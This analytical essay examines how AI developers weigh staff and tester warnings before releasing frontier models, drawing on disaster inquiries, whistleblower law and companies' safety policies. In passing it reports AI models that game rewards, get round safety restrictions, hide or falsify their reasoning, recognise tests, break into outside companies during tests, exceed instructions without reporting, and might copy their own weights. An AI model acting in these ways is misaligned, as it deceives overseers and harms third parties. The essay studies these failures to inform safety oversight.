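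The sources gave two technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking.

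An AI model may be able to recognise a test, so further testing may not settle whether it is safe as easily as it would for a missile or an engine. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a safe model always passes the test. If the test catches 80% of unsafe models, a pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe to about 8%. If unsafe models can recognise the test and only 20% of them fail it, a pass reduces the chance only to about 26%, and the company can't tell from the pass which figure applies.

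Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few for two companies that employ thousands of people, and some of them may work elsewhere. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute, but it cannot show what most staff think. Employees with shares in their company have some financial reason to keep quiet, which makes their warnings more credible. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in early trading that day, though the article may not have been the cause.

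An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements might slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model. In these replies, neither company disputed the substance of the warnings or addressed the accusation that executives would choose profit.

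One option under debate was for companies to reserve their most powerful models for their own use. The Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports this. Restricting a model to internal use protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from a model that gets out during a test.

Politicians responded quickly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the companies would have to shut if their models proved unsafe, but called the fears a distraction and no argument for regulation. Huang is hardly neutral, because Nvidia sells the chips that the companies use to train their models. But he also pointed out that AI companies already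 face heavy legal liability for any damage, which gives them a reason of their own to listen to warnings.

### Safety rule, commercial caution or public pressure

The companies present their holds as safety decisions, which could mean they were following rules they had set in advance. They could also have been protecting their business or responding to embarrassing incidents. A company can have several of these motives at once, but the timing of a hold and what the company gave up by holding give some indication of which mattered most.

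The evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic was following a rule is weak. A company following one would have published a threshold before it built the model, then held the model back because a measurement crossed that threshold. OpenAI said only that GPT-6.1 was not as good as the company wanted. Anthropic said its classifiers fell short of a standard that "we believe more capable models require", but did not say what the standard was. In February it had also dropped its formal pledge to pause. Tech Trenches complains that the training delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by a standard Anthropic sets itself.

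That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. OpenAI's mistake with the flattering update was to trust its figures over its testers' judgement. A company that learns from this will sometimes delay a release for reasons it cannot quantify, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether those reasons were good.

Commercial caution explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 fairly well. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and fails to report what it did, so OpenAI might have held the model even if it had cared only about sales. Bloomberg describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI released the replacement two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. With a rival drawing so much attention, releasing a flawed agent could have been a costly embarrassment, but so could a long absence from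 the market.

The same explanation is less convincing for Anthropic's pause on general release. Weak misuse classifiers mainly endanger third parties, such as victims of cyberattacks, and paying customers might never notice the weakness, though Anthropic could still fear lawsuits or new laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the company has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. It had certainly risked its military business that year by refusing to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the company's strategy, thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term harm to itself to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

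Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% after the essay, but nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. The company joined a set of stock market indexes at the end of the same day, so index funds had to buy its shares, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. Some of the rise might mean that investors thought the delay was good for business, but their approval would not show what Amodei's motive was.

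Public incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's training pauses. The company paused training in August, within weeks of discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after further breaches. At the start of September, Anthropic's record looked similar. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic paused some training after its own model misbehaved, and that it had earlier said it would not need to pause if it kept to its safety guardrails.

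Amodei said that no incident prompted the later training delay, but a run of incidents could still have influenced him without any single one prompting the decision. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the last few months had convinced him of the need to slow down, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in the Axios article, but the prospectus had disclosed it a month earlier, so Anthropic did not announce it in response to the article. Public criticism may still have influenced how Anthropic presented the decision. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, according to Nolan, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

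Companies held back some releases before the summer's incidents, so public pressure cannot explain every hold. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude Opus 4, when it had little to lose by waiting. It also held back its Mythos model for four months, from February to June 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited this second hold in October while defending the company's record. He thought that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of its lead as a result. Amodei is an interested party and made this estimate after the event, but it is the best evidence so far that an AI company will accept a substantial commercial loss without pressure from a public scandal.

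No comparable case is known in which an employee's objection alone stopped a release. The holds followed test results, incidents or the judgement of senior managers. This may be because employees' objections carry little weight, or because warnings that worked seldom become public, a problem that also affects disaster inquiries.

### How long to wait

People who welcomed Anthropic's delay disagree about whether six weeks is long enough to matter. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that stopping development would be neither possible nor desirable. Besides warning about readiness, he has warned twice about delay. In the September essay he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November he added that democracies must not let authoritarian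 states build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, want companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have companies resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

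Much of this disagreement is about how much a given delay reduces risk. If six weeks of extra work reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, the delay would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than 100 times as bad as waiting six weeks. Most people would accept that a disaster that killed thousands is that bad. If nobody yet knows how to solve the underlying problem, the same six weeks might reduce the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, and the catastrophe would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as the wait.

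Amodei's own proposals suggest that Anthropic's voluntary wait is shorter than he thinks the industry needs. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait would bear the whole burden of the delay and might lose its influence over them, so Amodei wants a law that would bind every company. Lifland responds that a law in one country would still leave the United States racing China, and that the US lead is much too short to cover the years he thinks the work will take.

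## How far the older explanations fit AI releases

Most explanations of why organisations discount warnings come from research on rockets, aircraft, weapons and reactors. Two papers from 2026 apply this research to AI companies. Some of the papers' premises are based on what AI companies have done, and others on the assumption that AI companies behave like NASA or Boeing.

### Two arguments from past disasters

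Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Before the Challenger launch, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the organisations drifted towards failure. Four mechanisms drove the drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and oversight that had lost its independence.
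2. Any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure is prone to these mechanisms.
3. AI companies show all four.
4. The mechanisms work through ordinary safety procedures, so a company can complete every procedure and still drift.

They conclude that safety teams, model tests and published safety policies give less protection than they seem to.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail to show that they are general. The claim about completed procedures rests on analogy, because nobody has yet traced an AI disaster back through a company's safety paperwork.

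The paper's evidence about AI companies is strongest for weak oversight, since the companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. It is weaker for production pressure. The companies certainly compete, but the paper supports its claim that competition has reversed the burden of proof with works such as Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which contains no observations of real companies. For structural secrecy, it cites safety researchers who resigned because their employers put products first. But a researcher who resigns over priorities has often delivered the warning and lost the argument, which is closer to the deaf effect than to structural secrecy.

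*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy) starts from two premises. The first is that accidents come from the way a system's parts interact, including its staff, users and incentives, and can happen even when every part works as designed. The second is that AI developers mostly test and improve the model, which is only one part. A model can therefore pass all its tests and still be unsafe in use. The paper adds that the AI industry repeats six failings found in past disasters: underestimating risk, rewarding the wrong things, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe components make a safe system, and shifting responsibility onto operators and users.

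The premise about interactions comes from accidents such as Chernobyl, but some AI evidence now supports it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got round a security check in a series of steps, and warns that each step in such a series can look acceptable on its own. The evidence for the six failings is less direct. One example is a healthcare program that used past spending to estimate medical need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, although its developers had worried about bias. Another is Meta's neglect of its own research on Instagram and teenage girls. Neither case involved the release of a frontier model.

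### Readiness without a shared specification

Vaughan's theory depends on a design standard that people can depart from, as NASA had for the shuttle. AI developers have no common standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a different set of risk levels or thresholds for each company. Microsoft, for example, defines its own risk levels, allowing release at low or medium risk and requiring further review at high or critical risk. Two companies could therefore disagree on whether the same model is ready for release.

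NASA engineers tolerated a growing departure from a fixed standard, but an AI company may instead rewrite the standard, so that no departure appears on paper. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traces changes to a threshold that Google DeepMind set for AI that speeds up AI research. The original version referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from 2020–2024 rates. The later version drops the figure and the dates, though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a revision by xAI that replaced "would" with "may" throughout.

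People who warn about a model also have less evidence to show. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. If managers demand proof that a model is unsafe, the person warning them may be even less able to provide it than Thiokol's engineers were.

Developers also update their models continually, so testing and use overlap by design. In weapons procurement, the main objection to such concurrency is the cost of repairs. That objection hardly applies to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because one correction reaches every user at once. But frequent updates make it easier for a model to get worse gradually. Suppose a company releases any update that gives harmful answers at most 2% more often than the previous version. After 20 updates, the rate could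 be nearly 50% higher (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) without any update failing the test. Comparing each update with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

Kroll and colleagues give good reason to think that constantly changing software can have a readiness standard. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and engineers can delay new features when the service exceeds that limit. The method works well for outages, which are easy to count and cost the company money. Harm to other people is harder to count and may not cost the company anything.

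### Internal use, reversible release and published weights

A developer can put a model into use in several ways, and the harm from a fault depends heavily on which it chooses. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? | Particular danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | Staff | Yes | The model may have access to the company's own systems, with little outside scrutiny |
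| **Hosted release** | Customers, through the developer's computers | Yes, but it cannot undo what the model has done | Many people may suffer before anyone notices a fault |
| **Published weights** | Anyone with a copy | No | Users can remove the safeguards |

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. They warn that a model used internally could sabotage the company's research or copy its own weights to another computer, and that a malicious employee could misuse it, especially a version without the usual safeguards.

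Harm can begin even earlier, during tests. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one by a Meta model and three by Google's Gemini. Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

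The older advice to hold the release and keep testing assumes that testing is the safer choice. But testing has caused harm before, as when Elaine Herzberg was killed in Uber's self-driving car trials. With a model that can act over the internet, a readiness warning may have to cover the test itself and come before staff start using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover more than a public or commercial release, so some rules written for launches may already apply to internal use.

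The earlier formula, *B*/(*B* + *H*), shows how much it matters whether a release can be reversed. Suppose waiting means losing 10 units of benefit, so *B* is 10, and a faulty model does 10 units of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three days, *H* is 30, and delaying the release is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 25%. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for a year, *H* is 3,650 and the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

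The advantage of hosting disappears if nobody notices the fault. The calculation also omits a benefit of publishing weights, which is that outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. That is a reason to publish if the model's worst faults are tolerable, but it doesn't help much if the first outsider to find a dangerous ability wants to use it.

### Rivals' dates and developers' tests

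Production pressure is the part of the older theory that fits AI companies most closely. AI companies watch one another's launches, as Boeing watched Airbus's. Ortutay reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An aircraft maker learns of a rival's plans years ahead, but an AI company may have to respond within weeks. Testing is the easiest part of the schedule to cut. Visible release dates can also help, because a company that sees a rival hold a model back may feel safer doing the same.

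The developer usually tests its own model, much as Boeing's employees did most of the checking for the FAA. Outside testers often depend on the developer for access. Delaney and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. A tester who hopes to be invited back, or whom the developer pays, has a reason to soften a warning. Testers don't always do so. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early model, and Anthropic published the advice. But one frank report doesn't show that the arrangement works, because outsiders can't see the reports that companies choose not to publish.

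### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's main answer to the idea that it releases models too early is that gradual release makes AI safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views. The first is that very powerful AI will arrive in a sudden jump, so developers should practise by treating today's models with unusual caution. The second is that AI improves step by step, so the best way to make the next model safe is to learn from how the current one works in use. OpenAI holds the second view, and its argument has four further premises.

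**Use reveals faults that tests miss.** OpenAI's July 2026 account gives good evidence for this. Staff using a new model found that it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Because this was a small, monitored trial, the example arguably supports trials rather than public release. Defenders of public release can reply that some faults are too rare for a trial to find. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000, but is almost certain to appear in a million. Even then, someone has to notice it, and users may not report a fault they enjoy, such as flattery.

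OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI said that staff had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since they regained access. That may well have been true, because the attack came from a test, not from staff use. The episode suggests that a company can watch one setting carefully and miss what the same kind of model does in another.

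**Early harms are small.** A weaker model can do less damage, so it is better to make mistakes now than later. This argument fails if abilities jump between models, or if harm spreads before anyone can respond. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI assumes an "economic normal", in which AI never changes the world enough to make ordinary economic intuitions fail. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits, and says it might then restrict the model to trusted users or secure settings. This is a sensible reply, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI would recognise such a model before releasing it.

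The dispute over GPT-2, an early language model, shows how hard it is to judge the timing of a release. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019, and now cites that decision as an example of outsized caution. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder, he argues that OpenAI was already practising gradual release when it released GPT-2 in stages, and that the caution made sense given what people knew at the time. Brundage has the better argument, because it is hindsight bias to judge the original decision by the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

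**Society adapts.** People learn to recognise AI-generated text, and companies repair weaknesses that a model could exploit. But criminals adapt too, and defenders may not finish before the next model arrives. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Supporters of gradual release can answer that secrecy would leave defenders facing a larger jump in capability later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. That gives defenders a head start, which supports choosing who gets access first rather than releasing to everyone early.

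**Delay withholds benefits.** Warnings about late release make this argument, and the Marines who waited for mine-resistant vehicles show that it can be right. However, some benefits don't depend on a public release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from a research version of Claude. OpenAI also suggests that it could release technologies developed by a dangerous model instead of the model itself. The strongest objection to this approach is that the developer would decide which problems to work on, and most people who could have used the model would get nothing.

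The premises about tests and benefits are the most convincing, but they support a limited, reversible release at least as well as a wide one. None of them supports publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are still unclear. OpenAI itself says developers should first consider how a malicious user could modify the model.

### Telling learning from normalisation

NASA's engineers also learned from use when they analysed the damaged O-rings. The important distinction is between a company that lets a fault found in use stop the next release and one that changes what it considers acceptable. Barkett and colleagues concede that the public record so far fits both learning and normalisation.

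They propose checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest that deviance is becoming normal. This is a useful test of learning, but it would not distinguish sincere managers from those who knowingly trade safety for speed, because both might cut tests when a rival announces a launch.

| | Companies are learning | Deviance is becoming normal | Managers knowingly trade safety for speed |
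|---|---|---|---|
| **After releases without incident** | They cut tests only for risks that data show to be low | They cut tests generally, even for new abilities | They cut tests when time is short |
| **When a rival announces a launch** | Testing time stays the same | Testing time may fall | Testing time falls |
| **After use reveals a fault** | They fix it or tighten the standard | They reclassify it as acceptable | They act if customers or the press may notice |
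| **Private estimates of the risk** | Match the published ones | Match the published ones | Are higher than the published ones |

Zhu's study comes closest to such a test. It compares 12 pairs of successive versions of seven companies' safety policies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That looks like normalisation, but the figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakening accounts for just under half of all changes. Zhu also didn't match the changes to rivals' launches or new safety findings, so the central prediction remains untested.

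The study also found that readers could not properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments from the company's own account of the revision, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu points out that structural secrecy would explain why such accounts are patchy, but not why they report strengthened commitments better than weakened ones. The pattern fits decoupling, an older sociological idea in which an organisation's public commitments diverge from what it does, though Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes. One weakness of the measurements is that Anthropic's Claude models helped classify the changes and no second person did so independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but they agreed much more on whether commitments had become weaker.

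To find out whether safety margins shrink after quiet releases, researchers would need to know how close each model came to the company's limit when it was released. A shrinking margin would not be enough to prove normalisation, since more capable models naturally come closer to limits on dangerous abilities. The telling case would be a company that added no tests or safeguards as the margin narrowed. For every release, including updates and internal use, the records would have to include:

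- the date when managers set the launch date, and the planned and actual testing time
- the test results and the version of the safety policy in force
- every warning, with its date, the estimated chance of a fault, and the reply
- any faults that appeared over the following months, whether or not anyone had warned about them.

Companies already have some of this evidence. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs to look for break-ins. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws give companies wide discretion over what the reports contain. Barkett and colleagues also suggest collecting testimony from researchers who resigned. This would be useful only alongside testimony from those who stayed, because people who leave in protest are more likely to have seen a warning fail.

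Researchers would need about 45 releases with a warning and 45 without to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in the earlier example, where 23% of the systems that drew a warning were faulty, compared with 3% of the others. AI companies that update their models every few weeks could together reach those numbers within a few years.

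## Arrangements meant to make warnings count

With better records, organisations could eventually tell which warnings deserve attention, but they have to respond to warnings before those records exist. A law that protects whistle-blowers does not help when managers have already read a warning and overruled it, so the choice of remedy depends on the stage at which warnings fail.

### Protection and rewards for people who report

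California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law. SB 53 gives them more breaches to report, such as a false public statement about a model's dangers or a failure to tell the state about a serious incident. It also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only under narrow conditions:

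- The employee's job must be to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.
- A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

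Few of the warnings described earlier would have qualified for protection. The unease that testers felt about a flattering version of ChatGPT fell far below the threshold. An employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face could have pointed to an autonomous cyberattack, but probably not to a billion dollars of damage. Outside testers such as Apollo Research get no protection, and neither do most contractors, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

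The penalties may also be too small. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns employers of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Institute for Law & AI says this limit covers other breaches of SB 53 and the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a better deterrent, because the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

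The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect more warnings because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The Senate text lists six sponsors from both parties, but the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He has also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence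 bill.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another federal proposal, which would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed it, employees might lose California's protections and depend on whatever the federal law offered.

Evidence is mixed on whether legal protection leads to more reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the 17 employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave such employees legal protection, but the magazine *CFO* reported that employees' share of detected frauds then fell from 21% to 16%. Dyck and colleagues found that people whose job is to detect fraud became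 better at it after 2002, which would reduce employees' share even if just as many employees came forward.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, provide better evidence that fear of losing a job keeps people quiet. After large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired, employees made more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely.

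More reporting can still be self-defeating. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which an employer could gain by harming a third party, an employee could report it, and an investigator could act on the report. In one version the employer could dismiss an employee who reported, and in the other the report protected the employee from dismissal. The ranges in the table cover less productive and more productive employees.

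| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Real misconduct that employees reported | 64–76% | 89–97% |
| Cases without misconduct that employees reported anyway | 14–23% | 38–81% |
| Reports that investigators acted on | 93% | 65% |
| Employers who misbehaved | 38–42% | 39–56% |

These figures imply that about 71% of reports were true without protection and 57% with it. An investigator gained 10 points by acting on a true report and lost 20 by acting on an unfounded one, so acting was worthwhile only if a report had more than a 67% chance of being true. Protection lowered the share of true reports below that threshold, and neither detection nor deterrence improved. Further versions of the experiment suggested that unfounded reports were only part of the reason. The design also made unfounded reports unusually tempting, because employees who expected to lose their jobs could keep them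 just by filing one.

Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that many employees are unsure whether regulators will investigate. A state that invites more warnings about AI also needs experts who can check them, or it may confirm those doubts.

Rewards have a better record than protection alone. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a large customer, but only 14% in industries where such lawsuits are not available. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

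Readiness warnings would be difficult to reward in the same way, because stopping a bad release recovers no money. Even a reward of 30% of a $1 million penalty would be only $300,000. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The federal bill offers no reward.

### Forecasts, premortems and outside reporting lines

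A manager who believes in a date can dismiss a warning about it as pessimism. Bent Flyvbjerg, who with colleagues accused the sponsors of transport projects of lying about costs, recommends reference class forecasting, which starts from the record of similar projects:

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Find out how far each overran its plan.
3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and add the corresponding margin.

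Suppose ten similar projects overran their schedules by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 100 and 150%. Eight of the ten overran by 70% or less, so a team that plans to finish in 20 months would need to allow 34 months for an 80% chance of being on time.

Batselier and Vanhoucke compared this method with standard ones on data from real projects in 2016, and it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. But a sponsor can pick a flattering comparison group or claim that the project is unlike any other. A better forecast also does not stop a project from overrunning. In 2004 a review used the method to raise the estimate for a proposed Edinburgh tram line from about £320 million to £400 million. The city built a shorter system than it had planned, three years late, for £776 million instead of the budgeted £545 million.

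The premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is meant to bring out doubts that a team has not voiced. Before the project starts, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. This should weaken the mum effect, since the leader has asked for bad news and everyone has to supply some.

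The experimental support for premortems is thin. Advocates often say that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying its causes, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and nobody has shown that projects with premortems turn out better. The exercise takes perhaps an hour, though, so it could be worthwhile even if it prevented few failures.

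If a project's own managers will not listen, staff need someone else to tell. American aviation has had such an arrangement since 1976. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. Pilots and controllers can now report such incidents in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. They have filed more than a million reports, so they evidently trust the system, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented.

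SB 53 creates a weaker outside reporting line. Large AI developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, update those who do every month, and give directors and officers a summary every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but welcomes this channel. It would bypass a manager who wanted to hide bad news. However, a quarterly summary is too slow for a model due for release next week, and directors may have no adviser of their own who can judge a technical dispute.

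### The power to stop a release

The US Navy gives technical staff a veto over whether its submarines are fit to dive. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men on board, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. Under it, a programme manager can choose only among designs and repairs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a safety office checks the written evidence for each critical part.

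The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. Other things also improved, including the submarines themselves, so the programme does not explain the whole drop. But a drop this large over six decades is some of the best evidence for any of these remedies. It also helps that SUBSAFE covers only flooding and the ability to surface, not how well the submarine performs its missions.

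NASA tried something similar after losing Columbia. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery, because pieces of foam might still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. He argued that waiting would squeeze later flights into less time, and that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. NASA's technical authority could vote against a launch but could not block it. Still, Griffin had heard the objection and had to answer it, whereas the person who made the decision to launch Challenger had not heard the engineers' objections.

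A veto can also cause needless delay. In the earlier example, a faulty release was nine times as harmful as a needless delay, so a hold was justified when the chance of a fault exceeded 10%. An official who takes the full blame for accidents but bears only a third of the harm from delay would hold the system whenever that chance exceeded about 3.6%. At 5%, the official would stop a release that was worth making. Allowing an appeal to someone who answers for both kinds of error reduces this problem, but it also gives people under schedule pressure another chance to get a hold overturned.

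### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof back on the sponsor. A person giving a warning can then challenge an assumption stated in the safety case, which is much easier than proving that the system will fail. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

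Safety cases can also be treated as mere paperwork. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without checking it properly, and the military team in charge had relied on both companies.

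Adding a second reviewer can let more faults through if people pass responsibility to the checker. Two careful reviewers who each catch 80% of faults independently miss only 4% between them. If each is less careful because the other is there, and catches only half, they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised the more basic objection that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One answer is to pay a critic to attack the argument. For an AI model, the critic could start by asking whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

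### Whether a company's own thresholds bind

Organisations can also commit, before they know the results, to a threshold that would stop a release. A company that sets the threshold in March for a June release will find it harder to persuade itself in June that a bad result is acceptable, although it can still change the threshold.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. The policy led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. But the company never announced a pause under the pledge, which it dropped in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.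 It instead promises regular reports on risk and a public plan for improving safety.

The company gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Its tests were often too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself.

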